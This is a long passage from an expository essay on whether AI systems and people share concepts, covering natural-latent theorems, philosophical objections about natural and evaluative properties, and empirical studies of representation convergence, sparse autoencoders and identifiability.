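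Both theories assume that the agents divide the world into the same observables. Demski points out that dividing observations into variables imposes a conceptual frame, so this is already a substantial agreement. If Alice compares the room's two walls while Bob compares one winter's readings with the next's, her natural latent might be the room's current temperature and his might be how well insulated it is. Kirchner notes that the same text could be divided by word position or by grammatical phrase, and that each choice allows different concepts. Kirchner also tried the score on features from small language models, but didn't test whether two good condensations agree.

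Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also assumes that the agents make exactly the same predictions about those observables, though it tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. An agent usually changes its ontology because the new model predicts better, as when de Blanc's robot discovered the fifth cell. The theorem can then apply only to the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity agree closely about much of the solar system, and a concept that is natural over those observations should survive the change of theory.

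The other agent's latents must also explain how the observables are related. A system can meet this requirement by predicting well, even if nobody designed it to have concepts. Suppose it sees X₁, keeps only a summary of it in memory, and predicts X₂ from that summary as well as anyone could from X₁ itself. The summary then mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it determines every redundant variable. If the predictions are somewhat worse, the shared information that the summary misses adds to the error bound.

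But the variable may be hard to compute from the summary, even if the summary determines it. For instance, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of the left wall's readings. This would satisfy the theorem, because a function from the encrypted copy to the room's condition exists, but Alice might never be able to compute that function. Condensation has the same limitation, since its score includes the text the clerk fetches but not the work of understanding it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Similarly, a natural latent for the diamond's location in the SmartVault would show that a direct translator exists, but not that training would find it.

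## Are the concepts people value among those that translate?

If one of Alice's concepts is a natural latent, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that she can restate it in Bob's model. But people can value a concept whether or not it is a natural latent. Temperature is one in a gas at equilibrium, but it is much less clear that suffering or justice is one in any system. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that many human concepts are natural latents.

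### Three claims in one hypothesis

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three parts. One is that most of the physical detail in any region has no predictable effect on distant regions, and a short summary covers the rest. For example, a water bottle contains more than 10²³ particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. Another is that many kinds of agents shaped by selection, such as evolution or training, should end up with roughly the same summaries. The third is that most human concepts are among these summaries.

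Some concepts could translate between minds even if the ones people value do not. Any mind that studied plants might find species and growth rates useful, but a weed is a plant that grows where a gardener doesn't want it. A theorem about the structure of the plant world could be true without guaranteeing that the goal of a weed-free garden will translate.

In the interview, Wentworth said that the mathematics didn't yet address which agents converge. The 2025 paper offers an informal argument. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two parts of the world have in common, so a system that predicts one part from the other with limited memory has reason to store it. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from either part alone, so a system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail has reason to track it. The theorem doesn't show that any particular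 mind will respond to these incentives.

Wentworth also accepts that some human concepts may not match the natural boundaries. When the interviewer suggested that people had once made such a mistake by calling whales fish, Wentworth disagreed, because whales resemble fish in body shape and mammals in metabolism and ancestry, and so belong at least partly to both groups. If a concept really didn't match, he would expect people to get confused when they used the word in conversation, because no two of them would have quite the same concept.

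### Theorems for infinitely many windows

AI researcher Nate Soares shares the hope behind the hypothesis and illustrates it with a box of gas. Suppose we want to predict one particle's velocity after a long time. Someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and an enormous computer could calculate it. Anyone with much less than that can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends on the average energy per particle. Even a superintelligence would therefore need something equivalent to the concept of energy. Soares hopes that "tree" and "window" are a little like energy in this respect.

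Soares was unimpressed by the mathematics Wentworth had produced by then. One central theorem applied only to an infinite collection of variables, but a concept such as "window" has only finitely many instances in the world. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made a similar objection to Wentworth's "telephone theorem". In that theorem, information passes outwards through nested boundaries, and in the limit only perfectly conserved information survives. But the concepts people use mostly matter at moderate distances. Information about a gear's speed is useful to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes it out long before it reaches another galaxy.

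They also pointed out that the telephone theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary that survives. The theorem would hold even in a world where no information was ever lost, and the summary could then be as detailed as the original.

Wentworth conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The later theory of natural latents largely answers this criticism. Wentworth and Lorell describe the handling of approximation as a major missing piece, and both their 2025 theorem and Lorell's 2026 proof apply to finite systems. We can now ask how well we can infer a gear's speed from one half of it, without requiring the information to travel very far away.

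The newer theorems don't show that compact natural latents are common, so the worry about size remains. They also don't account for the work of decoding a concept, as in the example of the encrypted thermometer readings. Another reader of the 2023 critique added that a theory of what all minds learn should specify how much data and computation each abstraction takes to learn.

### Which parts of the world to compare

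A more persistent objection from Chan, Lang and Jenner is that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. Their example is two particles that are always on the same side of a line. To put numbers on this, suppose both particles are near +3 or both are near −3, with equal probability, and each position varies independently around that point with a standard deviation of 1.

We can infer the correct side from either particle's position about 99.9% of the time. Once we know the side, knowing one particle's position doesn't help us predict the other's. The side is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

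But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the displacement between the particles. In this example, those two quantities are independent. You can still tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the displacement, so the side is no longer redundant. Both descriptions contain the same information about the particles, but the side is a natural latent only in the original one.

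Wentworth answers that physics provides a preferred way to divide the world into variables. Things interact directly only with what is nearby in space and time, so each variable should describe a single local patch. How we describe the inside of each patch doesn't matter, because relabelling a single variable leaves the information it shares with others unchanged. A physicist who works on a related problem in quantum mechanics reported that several researchers in that area also use spatial locality to choose their variables.

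The critics doubted that this was enough. A centre of mass is a reasonable variable for a large collection of particles, although it depends on particles in many places. Small changes of variables in overlapping neighbourhoods can also add up to one that mixes the whole system. The theorems of 2025 and 2026 don't settle this dispute, because they take the division into observables as given.

Locality is also less useful for concepts that depend on how several things are related. One reader asked where the number three is in a room with a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water. It can't be learned from any one of those objects alone. "Three" might be redundant across many groups of three objects, but someone first has to decide to compare groups instead of objects.

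In 2026, Margot Stakenborg argued that even heat depends on an observer's choices. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists divide the continuous range of possible particle positions and velocities into cells and count the cells compatible with what they can measure. They choose the size of the cells, and that choice changes the entropy they calculate. Temperature also has no single physical basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but the radiation inside an oven has a temperature too, even though it contains no molecules.

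Neither point much weakens the case for temperature as a natural latent. Halving the size of every cell adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy, and temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy. Physicists who choose different cell sizes will therefore agree on the temperature. A natural latent also doesn't need the same physical basis in every system. It is enough that the different parts of each system indicate the same value, as the radiation in different parts of a hot oven does for temperature.

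Stakenborg's point about scale is harder to answer. Molecules in the same gas move at very different speeds, so a chunk of one molecule reveals very little about the temperature. Temperature is redundant for an observer who compares large chunks. A machine that compared individual molecules would use different observables, and the translation theorem wouldn't apply until the two observers agreed on what to compare. Stakenborg accepts the theorems but disputes the claim that the important features of reality will generally meet their conditions.

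### Do different goals require different concepts?

Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the claim about minds. He thinks two systems share an abstraction almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these observers received different data, so Harwood also gives an example where the data are the same.

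Two agents each see a board of 6 × 6 black and white pixels and can move a cursor around it to flip pixels. Agent A earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Agent B earns points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the 4 × 4 square inside it. If both agents need short programs, A will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half", while B will use "rim" and "middle". They have the same sensors, environment and memory limits, and differ only in what they value. If A had plenty of memory, it might not need categories, because it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels.

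In the comments, Wentworth agrees that the agents must share an environment. He thinks differences in sensors matter less as agents become more capable. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they found the concept useful once their science was advanced enough. He also accepts that systems with different goals should converge, and says that a failure to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But he limits this to systems with fairly general capabilities, which the pixel game doesn't require. In his view, an agent can avoid natural abstractions only by being wrong or by using vastly more computation or data.

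The definition of a natural latent leads to a similar conclusion about the game. If the starting pixels are independent of each other, no part of the board contains information about any other part. The environment then has no shared structure for the agents to discover, so their categories can come only from their goals.

Agents' actions can create a natural latent. Suppose either A or B, with equal probability, has just finished a perfect game. We can tell which agent played from either the left or the right half of the board. Once we know who played, seeing one half gives us no more information about the other, so "which agent played" is an exact natural latent. A commenter makes the related point that if A and B played on the same board, each would have reason to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

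Human goals leave patterns of this kind too. The concept of a weed helps predict which plants will disappear from a garden, even for an observer who doesn't mind weeds. An AI system that lives among people, or learns from their writing, therefore has a reason to acquire concepts that are useful only because people care about them, provided that predicting people is worth the effort. Harwood points out that people needed years of study to understand the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar, and that only someone who wants to understand bees has reason to learn it.

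Experiments could show how far this convergence goes. Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that no major test had appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth said that an attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid, basically didn't work. He said a more limited calculation in an image-generating network went well, but he hadn't written up either result.

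The critics suggested starting with images of handwritten digits, finding the smallest variable that makes the pixels independent, and checking whether it corresponds to the digit and the style of handwriting. Later theory makes such tests easier to design. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes looking for stochastic natural latents in datasets and then calculating the deterministic quantity behind each one. The 2026 proof bounds the accuracy lost in that last step, but it doesn't predict how often such latents will occur or whether they will match anything people have a word for.

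### Natural properties as the default meanings of words

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Lewis used a similar idea of naturalness to explain how words refer to things. People have used any given word only a finite number of times, so its past use is consistent with many properties. For instance, "green" could mean green, or "green if first examined before the year 2100, and otherwise blue".

Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble one another. On his view, a word means the candidate that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. So "green" means green, even though the stranger property fits past usage equally well.

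Lewis applied the same principle to desires. A person's behaviour might fit a basic desire for a long life. It might equally fit a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and for a life lasting an even number of weeks if one was. Lewis held that we should attribute the first desire, because the second involves such an unnatural property. This partly answers the pointers problem, where too many utility functions fit the same choices.

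Lewis's standard of naturalness differs from Wentworth's. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties belong to fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from there. Whether a gas contains an even number of molecules is fairly easy to define in physical terms, but no single part of the gas is enough to determine it. A definition of "tiger" in terms of particles would be extraordinarily long, yet a few cells from almost any part of a tiger are enough to identify its species. Natural latents therefore seem a better guide than Lewis's standard to the everyday concepts people care about.

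On either standard, naturalness is only a default, which a word's use can override. An interpreter who gave naturalness too much weight might decide that "weed" refers to some group of fast-growing plants, and then remove plants the gardener wanted to keep. If people value things that don't follow natural boundaries, an interpreter biased towards natural meanings will misread those values.

### Does cruelty have a shape?

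The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that the things an evaluative concept applies to may have nothing in common that we could recognise without using evaluative concepts. Philosophers call this shapelessness. For example, a taunt, a beating and a deliberate silence can all be cruel, and similar acts can be harmless in other circumstances. If one act is cruel and another isn't, they must also differ in some other way, such as what the person did, knew or intended. But someone who made no attempt to understand why people object to cruelty might see only a miscellaneous list of acts, and have no idea how to extend it to new cases.

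If McDowell is right, an AI could have an excellent model of the physical facts and still have no variable that corresponds to cruelty. The translation theorem wouldn't help, because cruelty wouldn't be redundant across the observables the AI chose to compare.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 with an argument about learning. People learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways that other speakers understand. If the non-evaluative facts about those examples had nothing in common, learners would have no pattern to extend. Those facts must therefore follow a pattern, even if nobody can state it as a simple rule.

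Wentworth makes a similar argument about apples in the AXRP interview. A child can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. But for images of a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide them into apples and non-apples, so examples alone could not single out the right one. The child must already favour certain concepts, and Wentworth's explanation is that the world makes these concepts natural.

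In both cases, the argument shows that learners share a bias, but not where it comes from. Children have human brains, and they may extend "cruel" correctly because they wince at the same things their teachers do. A defender of McDowell can say that these reactions are what unites the cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that a brain is a physical system, so whatever it responds to is a pattern in the physical facts. Both may be right, because the pattern's description could be fairly simple for someone with human reactions and hopelessly long for anyone without them.

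An AI trained on human writing falls between people who share an evaluative outlook and McDowell's outsider, who made no effort to understand it. The AI has been trained to predict what people with that outlook will write, which requires a good model of how they react, so it may be able to recognise new cases of cruelty without caring that they are cruel. But, like the human simulator in the SmartVault, it may learn only what people would call cruel, and so pick up their prejudices too.

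### Testing warmth, suffering and justice

We can apply mediation and redundancy directly to some things people value, such as a comfortable room temperature. Suppose Alice is comfortable between 19 and 23 °C. We can determine the temperature precisely from the air in either half of the room, so we can almost always tell from either half whether the room is in her range. Comfort is therefore redundant across the two halves, and Alice can restate it in terms of any latent that mediates between them.

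Comfort doesn't mediate between the two halves of the room, because a comfortable room could be at 20 or 22 °C, so measuring one half still helps predict the other. It translates anyway, as Carol's median did. Bob might have no body and no reason ever to draw a line at 19 °C, but his model contains what he needs to draw it. Where the line belongs, however, depends on Alice. If she develops a fever and her comfortable range changes, no measurement of the air will reveal the new one.

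Suffering is harder. In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients are in pain, and of those, half are expressive and half are stoic.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Wince | Complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pain and expressive | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
| In pain and stoic | 1/4 | No | No |
| Not in pain | 1/2 | No | No |

If the two observables are wincing and complaining, pain fails both tests. Knowing whether a patient winces leaves an average of 0.69 bits of uncertainty about whether they are in pain. Pain also doesn't mediate between the observables. Among patients in pain, those who wince are exactly those who complain, which leaves 0.5 bits of shared information unexplained. The exact natural latent is "shows pain". An agent that looked for the most natural concept near "pain" and valued that instead would ignore half the patients in pain.

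Better observables might solve this problem. If a nerve recording and a hormone level both tracked pain closely in stoic and expressive patients, and had nothing else in common, the underlying bodily state would be close to a natural latent. But people who care about suffering usually care about how it feels. Suppose a crab's nerves respond to an injury, and we want to know whether the crab feels anything. If both answers predict the same recordings and behaviour, we can't measure from data how much uncertainty about the feeling remains once we know the observables. To calculate a redundancy error, we would first have to assume a theory of which physical states are felt.

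The result for justice depends on what we think justice is. Suppose it means equal shares, and each of two people independently receives one loaf or two, with equal probability. Knowing one person's share still leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the shares are equal. Once we know whether they are equal, each share determines the other, so equality fails mediation by a full bit too.

Income inequality should translate well if we compare samples instead of individuals. Two large random samples from the same country will give almost the same estimate of it, so it is redundant across them. But many people think that whether an inequality is just depends on need, on effort, or on how people acquired what they have. Two countries could have identical distributions of income, one produced by theft and the other by voluntary exchange. Each theory of justice gives us a different variable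 to test, and we can't use the test to choose between the theories.

We could test people's verdicts instead. Where nearly everyone agrees, as about punishing someone known to be innocent, we can predict most people's verdicts from one person's, and a shared standard may explain the agreement. Prediction is much less certain where people disagree, as they do about inheritance. This looks like Wentworth's sign that a word has no natural concept behind it. He remarks in the interview that social pressure can turn some words into bad abstractions, especially in politics. But the same pattern of verdicts could also appear if people share a concept of justice and some of them are mistaken about inheritance.

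## Do separately trained neural networks learn the same concepts?

Nobody can inspect a person's concept of pain or justice, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether a machine shares it. Two neural networks are easier to compare, because researchers can give both the same sentence or picture and record every number each computes. The numbers at one layer, or stage of processing, form the network's representation of that input. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, every layer represents each word or word fragment with 768 numbers. These numbers have no labels, and the 50th number in one network does not correspond to the 50th in another. Researchers therefore need methods for finding concepts in the numbers and for comparing them across networks.

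### Reading concepts from a network

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one concept in a network's representations. To build one for warmth, we could average the representations of many sentences about warm rooms, then subtract the average for sentences about cold rooms. The difference is a direction, and the further a new representation lies along it, the higher the probe's warmth score.

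A probe finds only distinctions that someone thought to look for. It may pick up another difference between the two sets of examples. Some truth probes, for instance, tracked a statement's political leaning. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check for this, researchers change the network's activity along the probe's direction and see whether the network's answers change.

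A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each representation from a large dictionary of directions, called features, with only a few of them active at a time:

representation ≈ constant + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + ...

Each e is a feature's direction, each z is that feature's strength, and nearly all the z's are zero. One such dictionary for GPT-2 has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at once. Researchers then look for something shared by the texts that activate a feature, such as a mention of chemistry.

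A description that fits those texts doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite a finding that sparse autoencoders can produce features with plausible descriptions even for networks with random, untrained weights.

### Comparing two networks

We can also compare networks without naming any concepts, by checking whether they treat the same inputs as similar. Nearest-neighbour overlap does this by finding, for each input, the k other inputs whose representations are closest to it. The score is

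overlap = average over inputs of (neighbours that both networks pick) / k.

If both networks include the same four pictures among the ten nearest to a photo of a beach, that photo scores 0.4.

This measure ignores how far apart the items are. Suppose one network places a kitten, a cat, a tiger and a car at 0, 1, 3 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 1,000. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. Global scores would reflect the difference because they compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The most common global score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. But a few large differences between inputs can dominate a global score and hide the networks' disagreement about smaller differences.

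A score on either measure can be low even when both networks have learned the same concept. Suppose two networks both record a room's temperature and brightness exactly, but the second multiplies brightness by 100. A room's neighbours in the second network are then the rooms with almost the same brightness, whatever their temperature. Its neighbours in the two networks may overlap very little, even though a probe could read the temperature perfectly from either network.

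Learned translation tests more directly whether one network's representations contain the information in another's. Researchers train a map from the first network's representations to the second's and measure how well it works on new inputs. The result depends partly on the map, since a very flexible one might compute a concept that the first network never computed itself.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

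*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either one recover more and more of the world that produced both.

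"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker models did. It then compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar.

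The highest overlap was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment. With ten neighbours per input, the two networks share 1.6 on average. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 if there were 1,024 inputs, the number used in a later repeat of the test. So the similarity is far above chance, but most neighbours still differ.

Huh and colleagues argue that few representations are good enough for many different tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. Every event in it produces exactly one picture and one piece of text, and the networks learn which observations tend to occur close together. The similarity between the representations of two events then depends only on how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance, which is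 the same for pictures and text. Colours give some support for this. Arranging them by how often they occur together gives roughly the same result for images and text, and the arrangement resembles how people perceive colours.

The argument fails when pictures and text carry different information. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could fully convey the experience of a total solar eclipse. They found that more detailed captions raised the overlap, as we would expect if missing information were part of the problem. Much of what people value is more like freedom of speech than colour, so convergence between vision and language is weak evidence about it. Developers also often try to make their systems resemble people, which could produce some convergence whatever the world is like.

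### How much of the similarity is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can seem more alike even if they have nothing in common, for two reasons. The first is width, the number of values in each representation. If two networks each describe a thousand inputs with thousands of unrelated numbers, some will match by chance, which raises global similarity scores such as CKA. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

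To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

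Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. Their claim that global convergence "largely disappears" is a little strong, since a correlation of 0.45 still leaves some trend in the global score. The language models also date from 2022 and 2023, and today's are far more capable.

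*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the surviving agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. The earlier comparison changed two things at once, since nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that both networks' trees contain. Some of these links have to bridge separate clusters, so the tree reflects how the clusters are arranged. After calibration, more capable models still had more links in common.

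You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length. As they increased this penalty, the alignment weakened and the trend with capability flattened. But even at the middle setting, a link whose two lengths differ by 1% gets only 37% of its full weight, and one whose lengths differ by 5% gets less than 1%. Two networks could therefore have roughly similar distances and still do badly on this test.

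*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) takes it as established that representations converge, but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. It also treats the inconsistency between similarity measures as an open puzzle.

### Translation without paired examples

De Blanc's procedure matched the states of two small models using only their structure. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with neural networks that turn a passage of text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Its method, vec2vec, takes a million embeddings from each of two networks, made from different passages, and learns to map each network's embeddings to the other's.

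Training has three main requirements. Translated embeddings must be hard to tell from real ones, even for another network trained to do so. An embedding translated to the other network's space and back must end up close to the original. Embeddings that are similar before translation must stay similar afterwards. When Jha and colleagues removed this last requirement, accuracy for one pair of networks fell from 91% to zero.

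The test was to translate a passage's embedding and check whether the second network's closest embedding was of the same passage. There were 8,192 candidates for the ordinary text and the medical records, and 800 for the tweets. The table gives the success rates for four of the twenty pairings, labelled by embedding model.

| Translation | Ordinary text, untranslated | Ordinary text, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
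|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first three rows, structure alone was enough to match most of the ordinary passages. GTE and Stella are both based on an older model called BERT, and their embeddings matched without translation.

The translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, and it did badly on medical records. Its GTR-to-E5 translations of those records had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the correct embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but the right record was the closest only 1% of the time. E5's embeddings evidently lie close together, so a translation can be near the right one and even nearer to many wrong ones. If an agent's values depended on a distinction that matters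 mainly in medicine, a good average score on ordinary text would be weak evidence that translation preserves that distinction.

Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, was also less reliable, with success rates between 0% and 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. De Blanc's search had the same difficulty with local optima. The test concerned whole passages, so a map found this way may not match individual concepts correctly.

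### One network, two lists of features

If networks share so much structure, we might hope to list each network's concepts with a sparse autoencoder and match the lists. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) tried this on two lists from the same network. They trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the features across the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the direction that detects the feature and for the direction that rebuilds it.

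In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. In the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

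The network was identical in every run, so this disagreement comes from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the autoencoder's training objective, which has many local optima. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. An older autoencoder design was also more consistent than the newer one they mainly used.

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. Some features in a larger dictionary were new, such as a feature for "make sure" that appeared in the 1,536-feature dictionary but not the 768-feature one. Others were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Still others combined several features.

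Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the combinations. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per picture. Because training rewards having few active features, a large enough dictionary may have a feature for "blue square" but none for "blue".

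To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions.

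An agent that values blue things could still restate its utility function in the nine-feature dictionary by adding up "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". This is like the random walk in Eisenstat's theory, where one of Alice's latents corresponds to several of Bob's. But someone searching the dictionary for "blue" might find "blue square" and miss the other two.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that much of the variation between runs has a similar explanation. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and a looser test for a match.

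The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run. Different autoencoders seem to learn different directions within that region, much as you can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance along two diagonal roads.

The unstable features also mattered less to the network's predictions. Removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to account for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Many of them responded to word fragments or punctuation. So most of what the network uses seems to be stable, even if the list of features isn't. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so a concept that rarely comes up has little effect on them. Someone might care a great deal about a rare concept, such as a particular kind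 of torture, and a low average effect wouldn't make it safe to ignore.

A mismatch between two networks' lists of features is poor evidence that the networks differ, because two lists for a single network can differ almost as much. None of this establishes that a network has one correct list of concepts that a better tool would find.

### When training must recover the world's variables

Identifiability theory is the study of when a learner is guaranteed to recover the variables that produced its data. In general there is no such guarantee, because many different sets of variables could have produced the same observations. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a guarantee for LeJEPA, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as two frames of a video, while keeping the overall distribution of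 its representations Gaussian (bell-shaped) in every direction. The Gaussian requirement rules out useless solutions such as Zhu's constant encoder.

Let z be the world's hidden variables, such as a room's temperature and brightness. Klindt and colleagues assume that the variables are independent of each other, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each changes by a predictable amount plus random noise. For the guarantee, they further assume that the variables are Gaussian and that

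next z = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next. The observations can be an unknown and very complicated function of z. The theorem says that the best possible representation is then Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

The proof depends on how quickly different functions of z lose their correlation over time. If ρ is 0.9, a learned variable proportional to temperature has a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next. A variable based on the square of the temperature has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and higher powers have lower correlations still. If a variable's variation is half linear and half quadratic, its correlation is 0.855. Training rewards high correlation, so any nonlinear distortion of the true variables makes the result worse, and the optimal learned variables are linear in the true ones.

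The rotation remains, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. Writing T for temperature and B for brightness, the network might learn

a = (T + B)/√2 and b = (T − B)/√2.

Neither a nor b is the temperature, but (a + b)/√2 is, so a probe could find the temperature from labelled examples. *DSReg* (2026) argues that no requirement on the distribution of the representations could remove this mixing, and aims to recover each variable separately.

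The mixing affects how an agent's values can be specified. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the learned variables is as good as planning with the true ones, but only for cost functions that a rotation leaves unchanged. A rotation does change a cost function that depends on temperature alone. The designer would first have to work out which combination of learned variables gives the temperature and restate the cost function in terms of it, which is a simple case of rebinding.

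The result also holds approximately. If training falls short of the best possible loss by δ, and the spread of the representations is off by ε, the expected squared error is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/[2ρ(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.14, or 7% of the total variance of two variables.

The assumptions are much harder to meet. Even temperature and brightness aren't independent, since sunny rooms tend to be both warmer and brighter. Whether the diamond is in the vault has only two possible values, so it isn't Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds that meet their first three assumptions, only Gaussian ones guarantee a representation that is a linear function of the true variables.

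If two networks met all the conditions, each would learn a rotated copy of z, so their representations would be rotated copies of each other. Rotation preserves distances, so nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA would both equal 1. The actual scores for vision and language models are far below 1. This doesn't refute the theorem, because those models were trained differently and captions leave out much of what pictures show, but it does show that the theorem's guarantee is far from describing these models.

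*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing classes of observations, if the classes are diverse enough. The proof doesn't assume a particular distribution. If the classes are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, the learner can still identify those.

### Tests on moral concepts

Few studies directly test whether networks share moral concepts with each other or with people. Most of the evidence on convergence comes from pictures, captions and general text. The studies on morality mainly compare each network with human judgements or a psychological theory.

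Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked whether language models distinguish different kinds of goodness. They described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, in four versions each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the actions' morality and the sentences' grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77, and that of an error-free sentence about paying for clean water 9.29.

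The model's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. On these sentences, it seems to have a concept of moral goodness very like ours, which then affects its judgements of grammar. Cho and colleagues also found directions for moral and grammatical value inside the open models, and these were entangled in almost all of them. When they reversed the models' activity along the moral direction, the grammar ratings became more accurate, so the models had been wrongly using that direction to judge grammar. The closed models they tested didn't confuse morality with grammar. Across all the models, size in parameters had almost no relationship with the amount of confusion.

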